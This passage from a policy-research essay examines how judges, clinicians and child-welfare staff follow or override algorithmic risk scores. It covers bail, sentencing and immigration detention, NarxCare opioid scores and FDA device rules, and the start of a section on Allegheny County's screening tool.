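Virginia has a separate checklist for sex offenders. A high score raises the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score changes nothing, so the tool can only permit longer sentences. Yet sentences for rape fell overall after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have served as a second opinion that judges could point to if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime. That would be the same protection from blame that Albright proposes for Kentucky, although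 Virginia's checklist does not recommend leniency. Stevenson and Doleac do not test this explanation.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates

Overrides in sentencing are hard to assess as right or wrong because judges can pursue several legitimate goals. Bail overrides are easier to assess where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city with such a rule, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

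The city's tool is another points checklist. Officials add up points for each risk and convert the totals to scores from 1 to 6. The tool recommends detention for defendants who score a 6 for new crime and release, with or without supervision, for everyone else. The judge can override the recommendation for any reason. Judges detained 12 percent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 percent of those recommended for detention.

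The law directs these judges to release most people, which favors the pattern seen here, with recommendations to detain overridden more often than recommendations to release. One would expect the reverse if judges mainly feared blame for a bad release. The study also counts a defendant who paid bail as released and one who could not pay as detained, and 37 percent of the released defendants had monetary conditions at their first hearing. Some of the "overrides" therefore depended on whether a family could raise the money.

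Overall, the judges released 83 percent of defendants, and the tool recommended release for about 84 percent. As a group, the judges disagreed with the tool far more over whom to release than over how many. Individual judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent, which makes a direct comparison of their results misleading. A strict judge may see little misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) because the judge releases few people.

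Angelova and colleagues deal with this by holding the release rate fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 17.5 percent. The comparison is with the 80 defendants who have the lowest scores. If 11 of those would have got into trouble, the algorithm's rate is 13.75 percent and the judge has done worse by 3.75 percentage points. In symbols, for judge *j*,

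Δ*M*(*j*) = *M*(*j*) − *M*(*s*(*j*)),

where *M*(*j*) is the misconduct rate among the people whom the judge released, *s*(*j*) is the score cut-off that would release the same share of defendants, and *M*(*s*(*j*)) is the misconduct rate under that cut-off. A judge who shares the algorithm's ranking of defendants but draws the line in a different place gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means that the judge picked worse than the algorithm would have.

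As with ordinary court records, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The study estimates this using the court's rota. Which judge hears a case depends on the shift, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants. For all defendants at or below a given score, the study plots each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fits a line through the points, and extends it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if all of them were released. Repeating this for each cut-off gives the algorithm's results at every release rate that the judges used.

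By this measure, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The average gap between the judges and the algorithm was 2.4 percentage points. For 1,000 defendants, the study's averages work out roughly as follows.

| How the decision is made | People released | Misconduct rate among them | People with misconduct |
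|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, as observed | 830 | 15.9% | 132 |
| Algorithm, same release rate | 830 | 13.5% | 112 |
| Lottery, same release rate | 830 | 14.7% | 122 |
| Release everyone | 1,000 | 14.7% | 147 |

The last row needs care because the misconduct rate covers only defendants who were released. Angelova and colleagues point out that the judges could have lowered that rate by releasing everybody, but the number of people who missed court or were arrested again would have risen from about 132 to 147 in every 1,000 defendants.

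The table also implies that releasing the 170 people whom the judges detained would have added only 15 cases of misconduct. That is a rate of about 9 percent, well below the rate among the people whom the judges released. By this measure the judges did worse than a lottery, but the result depends heavily on the 14.7 percent figure, which comes from extending a line. Its standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, is 1 percentage point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7 percent, the detained group's rate would be about 21 percent, and the judges would, on average, have done better than a lottery.

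The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. The gap is 2.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. Without the rota, the same records would have been compatible with any share from 0 to 98 percent.

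A focus on preventing serious violence rather than missed court dates does not seem to explain the judges' poor results. The results were similar when the study counted only violent crime, and when it weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and these judges tended to be the more accurate ones.

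### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, so people can improve on a score even in a five-minute hearing. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers adjusted for statistical noise.

Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups to find out what set the better ones apart. They could not rate individuals precisely, so the better group contains every judge with less than a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and some of them probably did do worse. The two groups overrode about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so override rates alone could not distinguish them. Experience, politics and a law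 degree made no detectable difference. The only statistically significant background factor was police work, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The most likely explanation is how the judges used information that the score leaves out. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report containing the score, the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict more. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to order addiction treatment or counselling. When asked what mattered in setting money bail, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and the weaker judges gave more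 to demographic factors such as race.

The two groups also responded differently to recent events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants. Misconduct rates did not detectably change. The judges could have feared being blamed for the next such case, or a vivid memory could have distorted their sense of the odds. The study favours the second explanation, but it has no measure of blame that would rule out the first.

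The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive, and it doesn't show that training would turn a weak judge into a good one. But it is relevant to whether judges should keep their discretion. Making the algorithm binding would prevent most of the bad overrides in this city, but also all of the good ones. The good overrides come from a small group of judges whom a court would struggle to identify from their records.

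### Strictness, and what judges do with a score in public

In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who released fewer people did not have lower misconduct rates. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, found something similar when comparing judges by how often they followed recommendations of release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges with high rates of following them released over three times as many defendants as those with low rates, but the defendants who came before the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more.

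Anwar and colleagues found that when judges departed from the tool, they often did so because they penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. Pretrial scores already consist mostly of criminal history, so judges seem to have counted the same facts twice in many of their overrides. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed recommendations, but half of the variation remained unexplained by anything the researchers could observe.

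Sino Esthappan's interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* help explain that unexplained half, although they can't measure it. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, all of which used regression-based tools. The interviews averaged 52 minutes. The judges described pressure to get through a heavy caseload, to protect the public with the least restrictive conditions, and to follow the law under public scrutiny. Citing a score to support a punitive decision was a way to ease these pressures.

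If judges generally behave this way, the reasons they state in court are weak evidence of a score's influence. A judge may cite a high score to support a decision already made, or be influenced by a low one without mentioning it. Judges' accounts of their own behavior call for the same caution. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. The survey and RAND's data cover different judges, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but few of the court records in Kentucky, Virginia or RAND's report suggest such widespread agreement.

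### A randomized trial in Wisconsin, and New Jersey's stronger duty

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the score's effect more reliably than comparisons between judges or years can, because the last digit of the case number decided whether the judge saw the score. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the checklist that New Jersey also uses, for every case. They gave it to the judge at the first hearing if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). State law required the judge to weigh the risks of missed court dates and new crime in all cases. The study describes no requirement that the judge follow the assessment or explain a departure from it.

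The early results cover first arrests during the trial's first year.

| Decision | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 132 | 130 |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 106 | 113 |

About three quarters of defendants in each group were released on a signature. Imai and colleagues conclude that supplying the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behavior. They describe the evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men with high scores as only suggestive. The counts in the table are also too small to rule out a modest effect. By a standard calculation, the margin of error on the share released on a signature is about 4 percentage points either way.

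The lack of an effect does not mean that the judge ignored the assessment. Defendants with higher scores received harsher decisions even when the judge never saw the assessment. The judge had a police affidavit about the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details of criminal history or family ties, so the judge probably already had much of the information the score would have provided. There was also less to change than in Kentucky, where lenient bail had been the exception before the reform.

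New Jersey uses the same checklist but imposes a stronger duty on judges, who must explain any release order that departs from the recommendation. This requirement has some force because a higher court can check for the explanation, as the appeals panel did in C.W.'s case. Virginia also asks judges for written reasons when they leave the guideline range, but failing to give them is not grounds for appeal.

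New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after its reform, while Virginia's incarceration rate for eligible offenders went from 81 to 82 percent. We can't attribute these outcomes to the states' different rules on explanations, because New Jersey overhauled its whole bail system at once and chooses judges differently, and Virginia's tool applies to sentencing. A trial like Dane County's could settle the question by requiring an explanation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

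### Immigration detention: when the tool stops recommending release

US immigration authorities, unlike Kentucky, removed a recommendation of release rather than adding one. Officers use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain someone, and Hausman (2024) found that releases fell by half after the tool stopped recommending release.

A fall that large suggests that the officers had been relying on the recommendation, or at least on the permission it gave them. It does not show how they would treat a score alone, because they always received the score and recommendation together. Albright could separate the two effects in Kentucky because the score was provided alone for an earlier period. Immigration officers may also have taken the removal of release from the tool's possible recommendations as a sign that the agency wanted fewer people released. If so, some of them were following their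 employer's wishes rather than deferring to a computed result.

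## Prescription monitoring: clinicians required to check a database that shows a score

A law that requires professionals to consult a record can also lead them to see a risk score that the law does not mention. Most American states require doctors to check a patient's record in a state database before they prescribe opioids and some other drugs. In many states, the same screen also shows risk scores that a private company computes from the record.

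Each database belongs to a state's prescription drug monitoring program. Pharmacies report the opioids, sedatives, stimulants and other controlled drugs they dispense, and doctors and pharmacists can look up what a patient has already received. The main purpose is to reveal dangerous quantities and "doctor shopping", in which a patient gets the same drug from several doctors who don't know about one another. An emergency doctor who has never met the patient often has no other way to see this history.

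### The duty covers the record

The early databases had little effect because few doctors looked at them. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, report that in 2009, ten years after Kentucky's database opened, only about 28 percent of those licensed to prescribe controlled drugs had registered to use it. Kentucky made checking compulsory in July 2012, the same month its courts came under an explicit duty to consider a pretrial score. Doctors and pharmacists had to register, and had to query the database before prescribing any Schedule II drug (the most tightly restricted category that doctors may prescribe) or any Schedule III drug containing hydrocodone, a common opioid.

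Kentucky's aim was "to assist prescribers in making appropriate treatment decisions", and to find doctor shoppers and people who might need addiction treatment. Doctors could skip the check in a true emergency, or when giving a drug just before, during or within 14 days after an operation. Unlike many other states, Kentucky had no exception for small or short prescriptions. Staff could run the search on a doctor's behalf. About a third of prescribers had registered by the month before the rule took effect, and close to 95 percent had within a few months. Monthly searches rose from under 100,000 to over 350,000. Most other states have since introduced their own duties.

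Kentucky required a search of the database. *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva, 2022) describes similar duties in most states, where prescribers must review a patient's monitoring data before prescribing. Under that wording, a doctor who reads the record but ignores any score beside it has complied.

Bamboo Health, a Louisville company, sells NarxCare, software that analyses prescription monitoring data. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023) shows the score in a panel above the patient's list of prescriptions, along with the factors that contributed most to it. Where a state or hospital has adopted the software, a doctor who opens the record to comply with the law will also see the score. A purchasing decision can therefore create a duty to look at a score, even if no legislature voted for that duty.

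Such purchases have been common. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, more than 40 states and territories run their databases on Bamboo's technology, and the company says hundreds of health care facilities and five of the six largest pharmacy chains use NarxCare. Fewer states have NarxCare itself, at least 20 according to a May 2025 news story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

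### From a list of prescriptions to three digits

NarxCare gives a patient three Narx Scores, one each for narcotics (meaning opioids), sedatives and stimulants, and a separate Overdose Risk Score from 000 to 999. A higher overdose score means the patient's prescription history is more like those of people who died of an unintentional overdose.

Despite the headline on the KFF story, the overdose score comes from an old statistical method. Bamboo developed it with a logistic regression, which turns a set of facts into a probability:

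*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + ...))

Each *x* is a fact from the record, such as the number of overlapping prescriptions, and each *b* is a weight that statisticians fit to past cases. The larger a positive weight is, the more it raises the probability. The company then presents the result as a three-digit score.

The factors on the current panel, which give some idea of what affects the score, include long-term opioid use, prescriptions that overlap within 90 days, visits to several providers and signs of a past opioid use disorder. A cancer patient who gets painkillers from a surgeon, an oncologist and a pain clinic could show most of these factors, as could someone who is doctor shopping, and the record alone may not distinguish the two.

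Bamboo lists important information that the overdose score leaves out: mental health and substance use conditions, diseases of the lungs, liver and kidneys, and any earlier overdose. A doctor with the patient's chart can often see these things, and so is well placed to improve on the score, probably better placed than a bail judge on a short telephone call. A pharmacist seldom has the chart, and for a new patient may know little beyond the prescription, the record and the score.

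The weights are a trade secret, but parts of the method are public. Bamboo Health's (2024) manual for users of Idaho's database has sections on how the company computes the scores and how it developed and externally validated the overdose model. Critics and the company describe the inputs differently. Oliva wrote in 2022 that Bamboo had conceded drawing on health records, court records, and criminal and sexual trauma histories to refine its algorithms. In 2023, Bamboo named only monitoring data as the input to the overdose score. Both accounts could be accurate if the product changed or if Oliva's list describes the wider platform rather than this one score, but a doctor looking at the screen has no way to check.

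Bamboo Health has changed how it describes the purpose of its overdose score. An earlier product sheet (Bamboo Health, 2022) listed the score under the heading "predictive risk scores". In a later list of questions and answers, the company contrasts it with credit scores, which are predictive, and states that it "does not predict if someone will experience an unintentional overdose death". The company's 2023 account falls between the two, calling the score an indicator of the likelihood of such a death. A likelihood estimated by logistic regression is still a prediction in the ordinary statistical sense. The later wording may be a fair warning that the score cannot tell a doctor what will happen to one patient, but it also makes the product sound less like a diagnostic tool, which matters for its regulation.

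Bamboo also warns clinicians not to treat the score as "the sole basis to grant or deny a patient medication". This is a weak safeguard, because a doctor who refuses a prescription over the score can nearly always name another reason, such as the dose or the patient's manner. The warning also includes no guidance on how much weight to give the score.

### How well the scores have done in tests

The main published validation of NarxCare is a 2021 study of nearly 1,500 patients with opioid prescriptions in Ohio and Indiana. The National Institutes of Health funded the study, and Bamboo Health (2022) quotes its conclusion that NarxCare can serve as an "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the scores were 86.5 percent accurate in identifying patients at low risk of misuse.

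The study compared Narx Scores with patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about their own drug use. It therefore shows how well a score matches what people say about misuse, but not whether a high overdose score precedes an overdose. The match was modest. The false positive rate was 17 percent, the false negative rate was 13 percent, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Patients with severe pain and those who were disabled, retired or widowed were the most likely to get a score that was too high. A score with these error rates could reasonably prompt a conversation, but it is a poor reason to stop someone's treatment.

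Predicting overdose deaths is harder because they are rare. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, 100 will die of an overdose. Even a score that flags 80 of those 100 and only 5 percent of the other patients would flag 4,995 people who will not die of an overdose. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged patients would die of one. A doctor who doesn't know how rare the outcome is may read a high score as a near certainty.

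In 2026, researchers rebuilt NarxCare's models from the technical specifications and applied them to monitoring data and insurance claims. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 across the versions they tried, even after they added social and economic information. The reported benchmark was 0.75. The company's own models may do better than a reconstruction, but because the weights are secret, outsiders cannot easily find out how much of the gap comes from the reconstruction.

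Changes in the drug supply have also weakened the link between prescriptions and deaths. Alpert and colleagues cite figures showing that prescription opioids were involved in over 30 percent of opioid overdose deaths in 2018. Parker (2026), in *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of “Fentanyl Free America”*, reports that opioid overdose deaths fell by about half between June 2023 and January 2026, and that synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl from illicit laboratories, account for 85 to 90 percent of those that remain. Bamboo began work on a new version of the overdose model in 2021, partly in response to fentanyl deaths. The new version gives more weight to recent prescriptions and treats medicines for opioid addiction differently, but it still relies on pharmacy dispensing records, which do not include illicit fentanyl.

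### What the duty to check did to prescribing

The duty to check the record reduced opioid prescribing in Kentucky. After July 2012, the share of emergency patients who received an opioid prescription fell by about 20 percent. Legislators expected the information in the database to cause such a drop. Alpert and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that doctors prescribed less to avoid the nuisance of searching the database.

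The study compared Kentucky with 34 states that did not require clinicians to check the database, using a commercial insurer's claims from 2006 to 2016 for 16 million emergency visits by adults under 65. Emergency patients cannot choose their doctor, so those who want opioids cannot easily seek out a doctor who prescribes them freely.

In the study's model, a doctor prescribes an opioid when its benefit to the patient, *v*, is at least as great as the burden of writing the prescription, *c*. A compulsory search raises that burden to *c*′, so patients whose benefit falls between *c* and *c*′ no longer receive the drug. This is the hassle effect. The information effect occurs when a search reveals a worrying history, which lowers the doctor's estimate of *v*.

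To separate the effect of hassle from that of information, the researchers compared patients who had filled an opioid prescription in the past six months with patients who had not. A doctor who sees an empty record learns nothing that would justify refusing, so any fall in prescribing to patients with no recent opioids must come from hassle. For patients with recent opioids, the fall reflects both hassle and information. If prescribing fell by 4 percentage points for patients with an empty record and by 6 for similar patients with a recent prescription (invented figures), hassle would account for 4 of those 6 points and information for 2. The researchers estimated that hassle actually accounted for 69 percent of the reduction and information for 31 percent.

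The calculation assumes that, within the same diagnosis, having to search the database deters doctors equally from prescribing to both groups of patients. It could also count some of the effect of fear as hassle. If the new duty reminded doctors that the state was watching, they might have prescribed less to everybody, and the method would attribute that drop to hassle. Alpert and colleagues expect this effect to be small because the database already existed and doctors probably knew that the state could use it for monitoring. But two thirds of prescribers had not registered until the law made them, which makes this less certain.

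Among patients with no recent opioids, prescribing did not change for fractures and kidney stones, where opioids are usually appropriate, but fell sharply for complaints such as low back pain, where they usually are not. Doctors seem to have accepted the hassle of checking the database when they thought the drug was worth it. In the following year, patients who had no recent opioids at their first visit were less likely to return to an emergency department, and patients with a history of opioids were slightly less likely to become long-term users. The data do not measure pain, so they cannot show whether patients went home with pain that a doctor should have treated.

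Kentucky's result depends on doctors having to search the database only if they prescribe, so a doctor who refuses can skip the search. The state's bail duty was different, because a judge had to hear the risk level whether the defendant went home or stayed in jail. A duty like the one on doctors makes refusing less work than prescribing before anybody has seen the record. This may be useful when doctors prescribe too freely, but when they have become too cautious, it discourages them further from prescribing.

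Studies of other states also suggest that strong duties matter. Ukert and Polsky (2023) used insurance data from 2010 to 2014 and found that only the broadest duties to check the database reduced opioid prescribing after emergency visits. The evidence on health is mixed. Cato Institute's *Do Opioid Restrictions Reduce Opioid Poisonings* cites the economists Buchmueller and Carey, who found that duties to check reduced signs of misuse among older and disabled people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, but had no statistically significant effect on opioid poisonings. Alpert and colleagues review some studies that did find fewer overdose deaths.

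None of these studies isolates the effect of a score. They measure what happens when doctors must search a list of prescriptions, so the results do not transfer easily to NarxCare. Hospitals can build the software into their own record systems, which makes the search quicker and so reduces the hassle that caused most of the effect in Kentucky. The score may then influence doctors in a new way, by informing or alarming them. If doctors or pharmacies act on a particular number, researchers could measure the score's effect by comparing cases on either side of that cut-off, as Albright did. They could also compare states that already had a duty to check and then added the scores at different times.

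### What clinicians risk, and what is documented

A doctor who fails to check the database faces different risks from one who prescribes despite a high score. State medical boards can discipline doctors who break prescribing rules, and a missing search is easy to prove from the database's log. Prescribing despite a high score is much harder to define as an offence. Bamboo states that NarxCare makes no clinical recommendations, and the doctor still decides. Without a recommendation, there is strictly nothing to override, so nobody can calculate an override rate.

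A high score can still become evidence against a doctor. Oliva explains that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, searches monitoring data for doctors and pharmacists who look like overprescribers. They can face a criminal investigation, the loss of their licence to handle controlled drugs, arrest and prison. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in Ruan v. United States, prosecutors have had to prove that a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorized. This protects doctors who make honest mistakes, but a score on the doctor's screen shortly before the prescription could become part of the argument about what the doctor knew.

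Anson's report includes a case that resembles punishment for ignoring a score. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist, describes reviewing the records of a doctor whom investigators had accused of inappropriate prescribing, "totally based on a risk score". In Webster's view, the records justified neither the investigation nor the request that the doctor give up the DEA licence. Webster does not name the doctor or say how the case ended, and is a senior fellow at the Center for U.S. Policy, which campaigns against NarxCare. The allegation about how investigators use scores is serious, but it does not establish that anyone lost a licence for overriding one.

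The powers are real, and Oliva documents law enforcement's use of the data. There is much less evidence linking a particular score to a particular sanction. Oliva's opening example, in which a doctor under investigation stops treating an Army veteran with a painful bowel disease, is hypothetical. But even a few prosecutions can make doctors fearful enough to change their behaviour. A doctor who has heard of one colleague's investigation may decide that treating a patient with a high score isn't worth the trouble.

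The threshold model from the bail cases illustrates how strong this could be. Refusing a patient with a high score counts as following the score, and prescribing counts as overriding it. A mistaken refusal leaves a patient in pain but rarely leads to an inquiry, so *F* is small. A mistaken prescription may end in an overdose, with a record that the doctor saw the warning, so *D* is large. With invented values of *F* = 0.5, *D* = 4 and *k* = 0.1 for the extra notes a careful doctor would write, the threshold is 4.1/4.5, or about 0.91. That doctor refuses unless at least 91 percent sure that the score is wrong. Concern for the patient would lower the threshold, as concern for the defendant would for a judge. Many doctors presumably do prescribe in such cases, despite the greater personal risk.

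### Two overseers, each able to refuse

A doctor may disregard a high score, but Anson points out that a pharmacy can still refuse to dispense the drug, or an insurer to pay for it, because of the same score. Every overseer therefore has to override the score before the patient receives the drug, whereas in bail one judge's override settles the matter, at least until an appeal.

Suppose a high score is wrong, and a doctor and a pharmacist would each recognize this and act on it 70 percent of the time, independently. The patient gets the medicine only if both do, which happens in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7). If an equally good insurer checks too, the figure falls to 34 percent. Extra overseers help prevent the opposite mistake, approving a dangerous prescription, because any one of them can stop it. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how common each mistake is and how much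 harm it does.

A pharmacist's refusal to fill a prescription may also raise the patient's later scores. Rochelle Odell, a pain patient and columnist for Anson's Pain News Network, asks what happens to a patient whose usual pharmacy turns them away and who has to find another every month. Each new pharmacy that fills the prescription adds to the record, and using several pharmacies is one of the warning signs. The same happens to someone who moves house or whose doctor retires.

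Oliva argues that the scores burden some groups more than others. The proxies for risk include paying in cash and travelling far for treatment, which people without insurance or a local clinic often can't avoid. If the calculation includes criminal or sexual trauma histories, these would tend to raise the scores of Black patients and women. The argument is plausible, but Oliva infers the bias from what is known about the inputs and does not measure the scores of different groups. The 2021 validation study supports part of the argument, since it found that scores were too high more often for disabled patients and patients in severe pain.

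Refusals can be dangerous as well as painful. Studies have linked forced dose reductions and abandonment by a doctor to a higher risk of overdose. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) describes people on long-term opioid treatment or in acute pain whom providers keep turning away. Michael Barnes, chairman of the Center for U.S. Policy, says the possible results of losing access to medicine include the illicit market, fentanyl-contaminated drugs, prosecution and suicide. But these accounts don't show how many refusals a score caused. Doctors were also cutting back on opioids for other reasons, including new clinical guidelines and fear of the DEA, and some of the same patients would have lost treatment without NarxCare.

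The case for the databases is stronger than the case for the scores. A list of recent prescriptions gives an emergency doctor useful information about an unfamiliar patient in pain. After Kentucky began requiring clinicians to check its database, prescribing fell most for patients with the most worrying histories, and little or not at all for people with fractures. Bamboo argues that adding scores helps because a long record takes time to read and a summary makes it easier for doctors to find what matters. A busy doctor might well miss an overlap between two drugs that a panel would show at once. But that benefit comes from the list of contributing factors, which a panel could show without combining them into a single number.

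### The petition to the FDA

Critics have tried to get the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate NarxCare. The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a device. Many devices need the agency's permission before they can be sold. The FDA has not approved NarxCare. Oliva argued in 2022 that the agency had the power to regulate it and should test whether it was safe and effective.

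The Center for U.S. Policy took up the argument in a petition filed in late April 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market*. The center called the software a misbranded medical device and asked the FDA to send Bamboo a warning letter, begin a mandatory recall and tell clinicians to stop using the scores. Webster focused on oversight, arguing that doctors need to know what goes into a score to override it and that the public material did not include this information.

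Anson reports that the FDA rejected the petition on July 21 as "not within the scope" of its petition process. The ruling was procedural and left open whether NarxCare is a device. In May 2025, the story on Awesome Capital reported that a group representing clinicians and pain patients had asked the FDA in a new petition to formally review the product.

### When decision support software counts as a device

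A 2016 law exempts software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6 and reissued with minor corrections on January 29, explains how the agency currently interprets them. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't name any opioid tool, so how it applies to NarxCare is open to argument.

| To be exempt, software must... | How NarxCare compares |
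|---|---|
| not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors | It uses prescription records, so it probably passes |
| analyse medical information | Prescription history qualifies; criminal history, if it were an input, probably would not |
| support a clinician's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Uncertain, because it produces a risk score |
| let the clinician independently review the basis for its advice | Uncertain, because the weights are secret |

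The FDA changed its treatment of risk scores in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that its 2022 guidance classed any risk score for a specific disease or condition as a specific output, which failed the criterion on supporting decisions. The FDA deleted that statement, which would have been a strong argument for regulating an overdose score. It now says it will not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would remain a regulated device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

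Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now reads the exemption more broadly, and warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Covington may be right about most software, but the deleted sentence was one of the most important in the document for a product like NarxCare.

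The requirement that clinicians can review the basis for the advice is now probably the main obstacle to an exemption. It is also the part of device law that most directly addresses whether human oversight survives. The FDA links the requirement to automation bias, its term for over-reliance on automated suggestions, which it says increases when people have too little time to consider other information. It recommends that developers, even of proprietary software, describe in plain language which data they used, how they built and tested the algorithm, and what information is missing for the individual patient. It lists a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a regulated device, partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced the suggestion.

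NarxCare's current panel addresses some of this by naming the main contributing factors, but it is doubtful that this is enough. A doctor who sees "multiple providers" beside a score of 650 knows one reason for the score, but not how far it would fall if the doctor discounted that reason because the patient has cancer. The 2026 revision makes the company's position easier, since it calls for a summary of the general approach at a level of detail that suits the user.

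The exemption also depends on what the software's maker intends. A warning against relying on the score alone is evidence that Bamboo does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on it. The warning therefore supports the company's case for the exemption, even if pharmacists routinely refuse prescriptions because of the score. The guidance mentions usability testing, which some developers may need in order to show that clinicians can review the basis of the advice. It does not require anyone to measure how often clinicians depart from a score, or whether they are right when they do. In September 2026, the FDA still listed the January guidance as final.

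## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County and Michigan

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault showed child welfare staff wrong scores for about two and a half years. Researchers later obtained the correct scores and could identify the errors, which is seldom possible in studies of bail or prescribing. The county also attaches a default recommendation to its highest scores, so its records show how staff responded to these recommendations, including ones that appeared only because of the fault.

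### What the tool predicts and what the county does with it

Pennsylvania law requires staff to investigate any report that alleges child abuse as defined by the state. For most other reports, chiefly of neglect, the county can investigate or close the matter. These discretionary referrals made up 79 percent of all referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

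Since August 2016, the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report, according to a 2024 review of research on the tool by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Removal stands in for serious danger, which often leaves no record. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using about 800 facts from county databases. That version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, but the county later dropped this prediction because people can report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

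The tool ranks each child's predicted probability on a scale from 1 to 20, with each step covering about a twentieth of the children in the data. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. In the first version this was

*S* = the largest value, over all children *i*, of max(removal score of *i*, re-referral score of *i*),

so a family with five children had more chances of a high score than a family with one. Since November 2018 the weights have come from a LASSO, a type of regression that shrinks or discards the weights of facts that add little to the prediction. This is closer to machine learning than New Jersey's points checklist is, but the tool still works by weighting facts from a file.

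As of 2024, the screener sees one of three displays. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the score, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are 7 or older, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects no investigation. In all other cases, the screen shows the score and the software preselects neither option. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they "do so regularly".

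Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that overriding the default to investigate a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but overriding the default to close a low-risk one does not. The county introduced the low-risk default later, in November 2018, for households with scores below 10 and no child under 12, and widened it in October 2019.

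The defaults come from county policy rather than statute, so the county can change the thresholds or drop the tool without asking the legislature. County policy also withholds the score from the investigators who visit families and the caseworkers who follow. This prevents a high score from influencing what they find in the home, and it lets researchers check screening decisions against the findings of people who have not seen the score.

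### How often the default held

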